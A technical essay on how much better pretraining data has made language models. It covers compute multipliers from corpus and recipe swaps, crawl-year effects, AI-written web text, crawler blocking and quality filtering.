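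Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, each about 3.16 times the one before. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest held-out loss on the corpus in use. If that split is near 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. By comparison, the full GPT-2 had 1.6 billion parameters.

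Every run used GPT-2's tokeniser, a context of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. Because the tokeniser was the same throughout, the results exclude any gains developers made by improving tokenisers.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, needed more care because a bad rate can make a good recipe look poor. Patel and Han swept it at five anchor points, covering three model sizes and two ratios of tokens to parameters. They then fitted a formula for the best rate, with exponents shared across recipes and a separate constant for each. For OLMo-2 they used Ai2's published rates for small models. They checked at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP that their rates were at or near the best, but they still expect the recipe multipliers to be less certain than their error bars imply.

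Each model's score is its average on the OLMES tests. To get a multiplier, Patel and Han take the reference's score at a given budget, find the smallest budget at which the candidate's curve reaches that score, and divide the first budget by the second. A multiplier of 12.0 at 10^19 FLOP means that the new corpus needed about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the same score. Each point on the curves averages at least three runs with different random seeds.

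| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| New recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The ranges cover one standard deviation either way, so the data multiplier could easily be 9 or 15. Taking the first point that reaches the reference score also adds a small bias toward early crossings, because noise can lift a low-compute run above that score, while downward noise delays the crossing only a little.

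Benchmark noise also shows up in the comparison of recipes. The later GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2 at the four smaller budgets but did worse at the largest. It had a lower held-out loss than GPT-2 on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, so Patel and Han suspect that the reversal comes from noise in the test scores.

The joint rate of 1.57× a year is far below the 3× that Ho and colleagues estimated from past models. Patel and Han give several reasons: their models are small, their context is short, they left tokenisers out, and another choice of recipes or corpora would have changed the result.

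### From 12× compute to effective tokens

If a new token is worth the same number of old tokens at every scale, one UltraFineWeb token is worth 12 OpenWebText tokens. A gigabyte of finished UltraFineWeb text would then count as 2.7 billion effective tokens.

The assumption leads to a testable prediction. At 10^19 FLOP, the model trained on the old corpus has 290 million parameters and uses 5.8 billion tokens. If new text is worth exactly 12 times as much per token, the way to match that model with the least compute is to keep all 290 million parameters and cut the text to 480 million tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, down from 20. Patel and Han searched over model sizes on every corpus, so their runs should show whether the best ratio fell that far.

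Evidence from elsewhere suggests that it didn't. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record page of Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small chat models, puts the compute-optimal ratio at 10.5 tokens per parameter, on modern filtered text. That is lower than 20, as the theory predicts for better text, but nowhere near 2. (The exact ratio also depends on the recipe and on which parameters one counts.)

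If the best ratio had stayed at 20 tokens per parameter, the model that matches the old one would have about 83 million parameters and train on 1.7 billion tokens. The 12× saving in compute would then come from using 3.5 times less text and a model 3.5 times smaller. But a model that small has a much larger model term in its loss, and with the constants from the worked example, it would need roughly 27 times as much old text as new to reach the same loss. The same experimental result can therefore mean that a new token is worth 12 old ones or 27, depending on the best ratios, which Patel and Han measured along the way. Until someone reports those ratios, it is safer to treat 12× as a statement about compute.

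### Why the two gains do not multiply

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and from recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, with one seed each, and fitted a simple formula:

OLMES score = mean + recipe effect + corpus effect

The formula explains 88% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.88). The other 12% comes from noise and from interactions, where a recipe works especially well or badly with a particular corpus.

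If the savings in compute were independent in the same way, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But 1.57× a year compounds over six years to only about 15×, about a quarter more than the 12.0× saving from the new corpus alone.

Both results can be true, because one is about points of score and the other about compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old pair gains 6 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At a given budget, new text adds 6.5 points, which is worth 12× compute if the curve with new text has the same slope. A new recipe adds 3.4 points, worth 3.7×. If the effects add up exactly, the new pair leads by 9.9 points, which is worth 44× if both pairs' curves are straight lines with the same slope. If the new pair's curve is steeper, at 8.4 points per tenfold increase, it still leads by 9.9 points at the original budget. But its score falls faster as the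 budget shrinks, so it drops to the old pair's score at the original budget after a cut of only 15×.

The result in this example depends on the direction of the comparison. Patel and Han ask how little compute the new pair needs to match the old one. In the other direction, these slopes imply that the old pair would need 44× as much compute to match the new one. Both comparisons are valid, but the second is the relevant one for estimating how much compute today's best models would have needed with 2019 text.

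An R² of 0.88 is also weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because the corpora probably produce most of the variation in the grid. If the effects on the score are roughly proportional to the logarithms of the two multipliers, recipes account for only about 19% of the total variance, and the unexplained 12% is more than half as large as that. Some of that unexplained variance is surely noise, since each cell is a single run.

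Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when changing only the recipe. The gains from four modern Transformer components, measured separately, multiplied to 3.55×, but reverting all four together made only a 1.33× difference. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Old parts can work better with each other than with new ones, so swapping one part at a time overstates what each new part is worth.

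When gains overlap, the credit for the overlap goes to whichever change comes first. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, describes the usual remedy. Train on all four combinations of old and new data with old and new methods, then split the gain with Shapley values. Patel and Han's three multipliers are enough to do this:

| Order of changes | Credit to text | Credit to recipe |
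|---|---|---|
| Text first | 12.0× | 1.2× |
| Recipe first | 4× | 3.7× |
| Average of both orders | 7× | 2.1× |

On average, new text still accounts for most of the total gain, 72% on a logarithmic scale. But its share ranges from 52% to 92% depending on whether the text or the recipe is changed first, and data progress ranges from 26% to 51% a year. The average of 38% a year is the better figure for splitting the joint gain between text and recipes. The 51% figure measures how much a developer with a 2019 recipe would have gained from new text alone.

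This calculation assumes that both single multipliers start from the 2019 pair. If Patel and Han compared the recipes on a newer corpus, 44× was the wrong prediction, and the shortfall is weaker evidence about overlap. The gap between 12× and 15× is also uncertain because the two crossings, at about 8.3 × 10^17 and 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP, fall between the same two measured budgets and so depend on interpolation.

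### The Pile and the choice of test

The Pile is newer and far larger than OpenWebText, but models trained on it did so much worse on OLMES that Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get its multiplier. Its makers had aimed for variety, combining 22 sources that included PubMed and arXiv papers, code from GitHub, court opinions, patents and parliamentary proceedings.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the ten tests in OLMES: MMLU, HellaSwag, two versions of ARC, PIQA, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, OpenBookQA, BoolQ and WinoGrande. Most of them ask about school science or everyday common sense, in ordinary English. If patents and code make up a large part of a small model's few billion training tokens, fewer tokens are left for learning such things. A test of programming or legal knowledge might well have ranked the Pile first and OpenWebText last.

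So the Pile's result reflects the test more than the quality of the Pile. Part of UltraFineWeb's 12× likewise comes from progress towards the kind of text that raises OLMES scores. That progress is still useful, because people want models that can explain things.

The tests also differ in how much they reveal about small models. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora with one recipe, in 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters. The corpora range from C4, made from a 2019 crawl, to several versions of DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus from 2024. On ARC Easy, runs with 100,000 times less compute could predict which corpus would perform better at 1 billion parameters. BoolQ was almost useless for this below the full size. An average over all ten tests at 10^18 FLOP therefore gets its signal from a few of them and noise from the rest.

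Small experiments can rank corpora fairly reliably. In about 80% of pairs, the corpus that did better with models of 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion. None of the eight variants of fitting scaling curves predicted the winner more accurately for the same compute. However, estimating a multiplier is harder than ranking corpora.

The Pile also complicates a well-known argument about private data. In the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one participant points out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two open model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. The open models trained on the Pile, while Gopher trained on DeepMind's private MassiveText, which held about 20 times as much text from books. Another participant thinks the books could explain the gap, but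 allows that better tuning could too. Patel and Han's result suggests that some of Gopher's tenfold lead may come from the Pile's weakness, because HellaSwag is one of the ten OLMES tests and the Pile is a poor corpus for that kind of test.

### Yandex's swap at 2 trillion tokens

Developers sometimes publish their own swaps, at scales outside researchers can't afford. The most informative is in Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report for the Russian search company's new open model. The model is a mixture of experts with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Yandex trained four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, changing first the data, then the architecture, then the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size), and keeping each change in later versions. Counting only active parameters,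 each run took about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3,600 times Patel and Han's largest budget.

| Tests | Baseline | New data | + new architecture | + new hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.25 | 60.08 | 61.35 | 62.30 |
| Mathematics | 68.83 | 72.77 | 72.07 | 75.40 |
| Programming | 74.68 | 79.20 | 81.98 | 80.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.35 | 55.75 | 59.05 | 58.05 |
| Average | 63.03 | 66.95 | 68.61 | 69.12 |

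New data added 3.92 of the 6.09 points, or 64%, and was the only change that improved all 13 individual scores. On MMLU-Pro, however, the architecture added 3.30 points and the data only 2.40. These results are good evidence that better text still helps at a scale where a model has plenty of capacity, which Patel and Han's experiment could not show.

The 64% figure is less solid, partly because Yandex changed the data first. It ran only four of the eight possible combinations, so the data's contribution can't be averaged over every order. If the gains overlap, as they seem to in the smaller experiment, the data's share would have been smaller had it been changed last. The effects of the architecture and the hyperparameters are also hard to separate. Yandex first ran the new architecture with the old hyperparameters, and the mathematics score fell by 0.70 points before the new hyperparameters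 raised it by 3.33. Some of that rise may be due to the architecture, which perhaps needed different settings to do well.

The baselines matter as much as the order. Yandex started from Qwen3-Next, a strong recent architecture, and a data mixture built around the corpus of its own earlier model, YandexGPT 5. A weaker starting architecture would have left more room for the new one to improve. Because all four runs used the same number of tokens, the results can't be used to estimate how much old text would be needed to match the 3.92-point gain.

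Yandex's new data is also a different sort of improvement from UltraFineWeb. Most of the corpora that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same Common Crawl. Yandex processed many more web addresses and doubled its raw corpus, after finding that its finished corpus lacked more than 60% of the pages most useful for its factual questions. It also added rewritten and synthetic text. It kept the pages from this diagnosis out of the new corpus to avoid training for the test, but a company that uses factual questions to find gaps and then fills gaps of that kind should still expect its factual scores to rise.

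### When held-out loss picks the wrong model

A second result in Yandex's report bears on all these experiments. The company's engineers had used loss on held-out training documents, as is conventional, to fit formulas for the best learning rate and batch size. To check the formulas, they halved the recommended batch size and adjusted the learning rate to match. The result was better on ten benchmarks, worse on one and about the same on 48, though according to the formulas it should have been no better.

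Yandex then compared rankings of models by loss with rankings by benchmark score. Loss on held-out training documents agreed with the benchmarks only 42% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of models ranked in the same order, guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 87% for loss on selected web pages, 93% for benchmark texts, and 94% for selected code. Switching to such texts raised the recommended learning rate from 5.1 × 10^-4 to 8.2 × 10^-4. Yandex picked the code texts because they agreed with programming benchmarks, so the 94% is somewhat inflated.

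When the corpus stays the same, held-out loss usually works better than it did for Yandex, which was comparing variants of a single system. Models with nearly equal losses are hard to rank by any measure. But Patel and Han used held-out loss to choose the best model size on each corpus before they used any OLMES scores. If this method gives a slightly wrong size on some corpora but not others, the error carries into the multipliers. Choosing the size by OLMES score would avoid this problem, but the scores are noisy and the runs would take more compute.

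### Upstage's data recipe

Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, though it gives less detail. Upstage, a South Korean company, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from its previous model's data recipe, and another on the same amount from the new recipe. The model trained on the new recipe scored higher in every group of benchmarks. The largest gains were 0.216 in English coding, 0.204 in Korean mathematics and 0.146 in English mathematics, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

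Those are very large gains for one generation. To make the new recipe, Upstage cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion by scoring each dataset for quality and removing documents that repeated one another in wording or meaning. It also set a minimum share of 15% each for mathematics and code, and made 60% of the mixture synthetic text. The biggest gains came in mathematics and code, so part of the improvement probably comes from the change in subject matter. The new recipe might have shown much smaller gains on tests of history or fiction.

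Upstage calculated how many tokens its new architecture saved, but didn't do the same for its new data. The architecture's saving depends heavily on the test. To reach a score of 0.55 on MMLU, the old architecture needed 671 billion tokens and the new one 210 billion, a multiplier of 3.2. To reach 0.63 on HellaSwag, they needed 377 billion and 210 billion, a multiplier of 1.8. Upstage also measured the individual changes by loss. The largest cut the tokens needed by 17%, and three others cut them by about 3%, 1.5% and 1%. If those savings multiply, together they give a multiplier of about 1.3.

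The same change, tested on models of one size, is worth 1.3, 1.8 or 3.2 times as many tokens depending on the measure, because a small improvement in loss can bring a large jump on a benchmark. This is a reason for caution about the 12× figure, which comes entirely from benchmarks. The multiplier might be much smaller on a neutral measure of loss, though there is no agreed measure of that kind.

### Which corpus stands for a year

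Patel and Han had to let one corpus represent each year, and other swaps show how much the result depends on which corpus is chosen. *Leaderboard* records how long nanochat takes, on one machine with eight graphics processors, to beat the original GPT-2 on CORE, an average of 22 tests. In March 2026 the project switched from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, and the record fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speed-up of 1.37×, although the new run also used a slightly smaller model. ClimbMix contains 400 billion tokens, according to *CLIMB*, Nvidia's description of the method. Its makers sorted documents into clusters by meaning and used small trial models to search for the best proportions of each cluster.

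Karpathy had previously tried FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo, and each time the result got worse. That is surprising for DCLM. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) quotes results for models with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, where the model trained on DCLM scored 53.4% on MMLU and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored only 42.9%. So FineWeb-Edu was the better corpus for a model about as good as GPT-2, but DCLM was much better for one that took roughly a thousand times more compute. The tests also differed, so scale may not be the only reason. The multiplier for 2024 would therefore depend on which of these two corpora was chosen to represent that year.

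*FLUX* (2026) also shows how much corpora from the same year can differ. It trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of three corpora. Its own new corpus averaged 51.92 on nine benchmarks, DCLM 50.48 and FineWeb 48.83. DCLM and FineWeb both date from 2024, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between DCLM and the 2026 corpus. The measured gain from 2024 to 2026 is therefore about half as large with DCLM as the baseline as it is with FineWeb.

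Differences this small also need repeated runs. Karpathy ran the ClimbMix version of nanochat seven times with identical settings. The average score beat GPT-2, but three of the seven runs didn't, and just changing the order of the training files moved the result. Magnusson and colleagues found that for some corpora, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 points on most tests. FLUX's advantage over DCLM is 1.44 points, and Yandex's gain from hyperparameters is 0.51. Averaging over many tests reduces the noise, so either difference could be real, but neither is reliable evidence on its own.

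*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) compares the first and second versions of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese corpus, using models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained with about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The models trained on the second version did significantly better, despite using slightly less text (46 billion tokens against 52 billion). However, the developers used saved checkpoints from their earlier models for the first version, so the training methods may have differed as well as the text.

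### What small public experiments miss

Patel and Han say their results may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk, but a large one can perhaps absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Yandex's run shows that new data can still bring several points at 3,600 times the compute, but its new data included much more than better filtering. Finding out whether the gains from filtering shrink with scale takes experiments on filtering itself.

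OpenWebText's small size also makes it a poor reference at larger scales. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than three times Patel and Han's largest budget, uses all 9 billion tokens in the corpus. Beyond that point, a model trained on OpenWebText has to repeat text, so a multiplier measured against it reflects both the newer corpus's higher quality and its larger size. A larger version of the experiment would need a larger old corpus, such as C4.

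Small experiments are probably even less fair to the recipes. Patel and Han argue that the main value of new recipes was in making large training runs possible. Several of the changes keep gradients from exploding in big models or make long contexts practical. Neither matters much at 290 million parameters, so the 3.7× figure leaves out most of that value. At the frontier, the ratio between the two gains could therefore be quite different from the 3.24 that Patel and Han report, and my guess is that it is smaller.

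 That last step is a judgement, since nobody has run the comparison at frontier scale.

Comparisons of public web corpora leave out the private text that the leading laboratories buy, commission or generate. The laboratories' data may have improved faster than the public corpora, or it may have been good early, as Gopher's books suggest, and improved more slowly since.

The other gap is post-training. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. Some pretraining text may improve results only at that stage. Yandex added records of models using tools to its pretraining data, and scores on tasks that require tools improved after later fine-tuning. OLMES tests models straight after pretraining, so its scores would reflect little of the benefit of such text.

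## Web text from different years under the same processing

When Patel and Han replaced OpenWebText with UltraFineWeb, they changed both the web pages and the software that selected them. Researchers keep the software fixed and vary only the date of the crawl to find out whether the web itself has become better or worse training material. The date seems to matter little on tests of general skill, but models trained on a newer crawl do better on text about recent things, and adding more old text often can't make up the difference.

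A 2025 crawl includes pages written that year along with pages that have been online since 2005. Comparing crawls from two years therefore understates how much the text written in those two years differs.

### Two models for every crawl

The largest comparison is in Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which describes how the company built the corpus of that name from 96 Common Crawl snapshots dated 2013 to 2024. The team applied the same basic filters to every snapshot and removed duplicates within each one. For each snapshot, it then trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaged the test scores of both models' last three checkpoints. Each of the 192 models took about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP to train, 29 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget.

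Some snapshots did far worse than others. The team checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether test questions had leaked into the text, but found no conclusive explanation. With two runs per snapshot, small differences between neighbouring crawls mean little.

Changes in the crawler may be partly responsible. In 2017, Common Crawl added pages within two links of the million most popular domains. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that the number of distinct websites doubled that year in one filtered corpus and tripled in two others. A difference between 2016 and 2018 text can therefore come from Common Crawl's choice of pages rather than a change in what people were writing.

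### General skill and the year of the crawl

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), an Apple project, processed English text from 114 monthly crawls, from May 2013 to July 2024, with one pipeline. It left out the usual final quality classifier because that classifier had been trained on text from all periods. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013 alone scored 48.5 on CORE, the test average that nanochat uses. Further training on the 113 later months, mixed together, raised its score to 49.9. A model trained from scratch on 220 billion tokens from all the months scored 50.6.

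Together, eleven years of newer text and twice as many tokens added 2.1 points, and the extra tokens alone might explain most of that. When the team instead trained the 2013 model on another 110 billion tokens, month by month and without repeating old text, the score stayed at 48.5. The low learning rate in those later rounds may have held the score back. Li and colleagues also cite Drinkall and colleagues (2024), who trained a series of models on news and Wikipedia with successive cutoff dates and saw no difference over time on tests with fixed questions.

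Automatic quality scores show no consistent trend across years. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, rebuilt C4 with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and a standard quality classifier rated the later versions lower. Thomas and colleagues found almost constant average scores from year to year in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, but those two corpora contain only pages that had passed a quality filter. If the web got worse, the filter could keep a smaller share of pages while the average score of those it kept stayed the same. A gigabyte of raw web text would then be worth less, even though the value of a gigabyte of filtered text hadn't changed.

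On this evidence, newer web text probably has a data multiplier close to 1 for general skill when the processing is the same, at least up to 2024. Most of Patel and Han's 12× would then come from better selection and cleaning. The evidence doesn't rule out a modest multiplier, because even one point on CORE can correspond to a large difference in compute where scores rise slowly with it.

### Models predict their own period best

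The year of the pretraining text matters much more when the test data also come from a particular year. Longpre and colleagues took 1.5-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on a different rebuilt version of C4, and fine-tuned them on five tasks from news, Twitter and science. They then tested the models on data from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.41 points on average, even when the fine-tuning data came from the same period as the test. Scores fell by 0.59 and 0.73 points a year on the two news tasks, and by 0.23 to 0.28 on the other three. Pretraining text newer than the test also lowered scores, and models trained on text up to 2022 did worse on tests from the Obama years than models trained on older text.

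A model with 20 million parameters lost only 0.08 points a year, with almost no correlation between the gap in years and the score. Experiments with very small models can therefore miss the effect.

The 2026 follow-up by Thomas and colleagues is cleaner because it needs no fine-tuning. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three corpora, then measured each model's loss on every year. Text from some years is harder to predict, so they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The difference, called excess loss here, grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years in all three corpora. It grew faster when models trained on older text were tested on newer text than the other way round.

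That asymmetry could mean that newer text is better in general. Suppose a model's loss is the difficulty of the test year, plus a penalty m for the distance in time, plus a term u that is smaller for more useful training text. After the subtraction,

excess loss, old text to new test = m + (u_old − u_new)

excess loss, new text to old test = m − (u_old − u_new)

Half the difference between the two directions would then measure the general advantage of newer text. But a 2023 crawl also contains many pages that were already online in 2013, so training on it covers both periods. That would produce the same asymmetry even if newer text were no better. Since scores on undated tests hardly move, this overlap seems a more likely explanation than better text, though the experiment can't separate the two.

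### Novelty without an older equivalent

Li and colleagues also show that the value of newer text depends on the subject. They trained models from scratch with cutoffs about two years apart, each on everything available by its cutoff. They then compared each earlier model with the final one, from July 2024, on text that appeared after the earlier model's cutoff.

| Text from after the cutoff | Extra loss relative to the July 2024 model |
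|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | 0.196 |
| General web pages | 0.163 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.146 |
| News sites | 0.107 |
| Wikipedia names, changed passages | 0.080 |
| Wikipedia names, unchanged passages | 0.061 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.015 |
| Mathematics answers | −0.022 |

PyTorch and NumPy are both programming libraries, but PyTorch came out in 2016 and NumPy's history goes back to 1995. A model could learn a good deal about NumPy from the oldest crawls, but nothing about PyTorch. On mathematics questions, the older models did better than the final one, despite training on fewer tokens. Crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful for these questions, probably because they contained more relevant pages.

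The gap on general web pages is too large to express sensibly in effective tokens. The earlier models had trained on between 110 and 220 billion tokens. With the constants from the worked example, the data term at 110 billion tokens is 0.190, so reducing it by 0.163 would take more than 200 times as much old text. At 220 billion tokens the data term is 0.147, which is less than 0.163, so no amount of old text would be enough. This calculation is rough because the constants come from a different corpus, but the result has the same form as the lower floor in the earlier table of three corpora.

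Only part of that gap comes from new facts. The extra loss on unchanged Wikipedia passages was about three quarters of the extra loss on changed ones. The earlier models' smaller token counts explain some of this. Page layouts and writing habits also change, and a model that has learned the recent ones gets a lower loss on recent pages even if it knows no new facts. Loss on recent web text therefore exaggerates how much knowledge a new crawl adds.

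Dated questions measure that knowledge more directly. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) further trained six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu pages crawled after the models' original cutoffs. It tested them on questions harvested from daily news and, separately, on thirteen standard tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU. It reports that the models took in new knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, a collapse in their earlier abilities. Using both sets of tests is the right design because a gain in new knowledge is weak evidence of a gain in general skill, and vice versa.

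For the same reason, a data multiplier shouldn't include novelty. A model can't learn about COVID-19 from any amount of 2018 text, so the multiplier of 2021 text is infinite on a test about the pandemic, but it may be 1 on a test of arithmetic. An average of the two would depend entirely on how many pandemic questions the test's makers included. It is more useful to give the multiplier for general skill and state separately which events, products and discoveries the new text covers.

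### How much of a new crawl is new

Successive crawls overlap heavily because the crawler keeps returning to the same pages. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in 96 crawls in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Removing near-copies within each crawl left 20 trillion tokens, or about 208 billion per crawl. Removing them across all the crawls left 4 trillion, or about 42 billion per crawl. On average, about four fifths of a cleaned crawl duplicates text in some other crawl. A simpler rule, keeping one copy per web address, removed 71.5% of the 20 trillion tokens.

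The text unique to a crawl can be worse for training than the text it shares with later crawls. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across crawls, working backwards from the newest, so a crawl from late 2013 kept only text that appeared in no later crawl, about 31 billion tokens. A model trained on this remainder did worse than one trained on the text they had removed from that crawl, after they removed the duplicates within that text. The remainder had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Perhaps good pages tend to stay online for years, so that later crawls find them again, while junk disappears.

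This means that a developer who already has the older crawls gets far less from the next one than its size suggests. The new pages in a 2026 crawl aren't necessarily junk, since nobody yet knows which of them will last. Li and colleagues removed from each month's text anything that had already appeared earlier in the same ten-month window. Their models got slightly better at Wikipedia and slightly worse at PyTorch, and their CORE scores moved by 0.3 points or less.

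### AI-written pages

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, language models have written a growing share of new web text. Hugging Face tracked this by counting seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until a crawl in early 2023 and then rose steeply. The most recent crawls still did well in the comparison of snapshots, so the AI-written text apparently did no drastic harm. Hugging Face cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

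In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' error rates, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. At these rates, the share was about 7% in early 2024, when FineWeb's snapshots end, so Hugging Face's reassuring result comes from a web where AI text was less than a third as common as in August 2026.

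A simple calculation gives an estimate of the damage to general skill. If AI-written pages taught a model nothing and were as long as other pages, an unfiltered crawl from August 2026 would be worth 24% less per token than one without them. Another year's rise of 8.1 points would remove about 11% of the remaining value. That is a serious yearly loss, but data selection has improved much faster than that. The true loss could be larger or smaller. Errors in AI-written text could make it harmful to train on, but clear machine prose could be better training material than the average web page, as experiments with deliberately rewritten text suggest.

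The share of AI text in a finished corpus may also differ considerably from its share on the web. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Government and university sites also had less. About four fifths of the growth in AI text came from sites with few important links, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. A filter that favours well-known sources will remove some of this text even if it does not detect AI text.

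The outlook for novelty is worse. A language model can write about a recent event only if it gets the facts from a person or from newer text, so many AI-written pages will have a recent date but contain no recent information.

### Sites that block crawlers

Meanwhile, many of the sites that do report new facts have started turning crawlers away. A website can use a robots.txt file to ask named crawlers to stay out. Crawlers can ignore the request, but Common Crawl and the large search engines respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit for the Data Provenance Initiative, tracked these files across 14,000 web domains.

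In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from domains that completely barred at least one crawler used by AI developers or web archives. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7%. Among the largest sources it was 20 to 33%, up from under 3% a year earlier, and among news sites it was nearly 45%, up from 3%. The audit forecast that another 2 to 4% of all tokens would be restricted in this way by April 2025.

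These figures overstate the loss to any one developer because they count a site even if it bars only one crawler. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 13.3% barred Common Crawl's. Terms of service restrict more of the text, 45 to 55% of tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

Old crawls also contain text that new ones can't collect because sites have since blocked the crawlers. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and captions taken from Common Crawl, and found 353,000 robots.txt files that named Common Crawl's crawler. It suggests that the owners added these rules after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Some developers now honour such rules retroactively. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, they deleted text from FineWeb and its multilingual successor if it came from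 sites that had since blocked AI crawlers. English lost more tokens than the other languages did.

Respecting blocks has so far had almost no effect on general skill. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that did and didn't respect the blocks in place in January 2025, and found a difference in general knowledge of close to 0%. But in biomedicine, leaving out the major publishers lowered performance. News is probably more exposed, because nearly half of its tokens were already behind blocks in 2024 and older text can't replace them. Losing that text would hardly change scores on a benchmark like OLMES.

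## Experiments on quality filtering

Better selection and cleaning probably explain most of Patel and Han's 12×, and the biggest change has been in filtering. Rule-based filters keep about a seventh of raw web text, while one of the strictest public filters, which adds a trained classifier, keeps about a fiftieth. Models trained on the stricter selection do much better for the same compute. But part of that gain comes from choosing text that resembles the tests. Experiments also suggest that a large enough model, trained for long enough, learns more from the unfiltered web.

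### Rules that remove junk

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a testbed for comparing filters. All users start from the same pool of 240 trillion raw tokens, which covers all of Common Crawl before 2023, and train with the same recipe, so differences in score come from the choice of text.

Some of the gain comes from better text extraction, before any filtering. C4 is built from Common Crawl's plain-text version of each page, which contains a lot of leftover menus and boilerplate. When Li and colleagues switched to better extraction software, the CORE scores of 1.4-billion-parameter models rose from 20.7 to more than 24.

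Rules then remove pages that look like junk. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues dropped adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that failed the rules DeepMind had written for MassiveText, such as limits on repetition. That left 36 trillion tokens, which deduplication and further rules cut to 15 trillion.

One of C4's filtering rules deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark. It raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, more than any other C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. To find rules that remove less text, Penedo and colleagues compared two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which they knew to be worse, on more than 50 statistics. This gave them 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models. The three best remove a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters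 are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they delete about 22% of the tokens and raise the average test score by about 1%.

Rule-based pipelines discard most of the web, largely because most of it isn't in English. The first stage of *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, removed 84.2% of the data by size, and its language filter alone removed 61.7%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the DataComp-LM filters on a random sample of the 240-trillion-token pool. The English filter kept 28.2% of the tokens, and the full set of rules, modeled on those used for the 2023 corpus RefinedWeb, kept 13%.

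### Classifiers that pick out good pages

A classifier can filter text further by learning from examples what good text looks like. Li and colleagues trained fastText, a small program that judges a page by its words and short phrases, on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random pages from the rule-filtered web. They then used it to score every page by its resemblance to the good examples and kept the top 10%.

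The simple fastText classifier beat more elaborate methods. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, filtering by rules alone gave a CORE score of 27.5, and the classifier gave 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful gave 28.6. Keeping the pages that other sites linked to most gave 26.1, which is worse than using rules alone.

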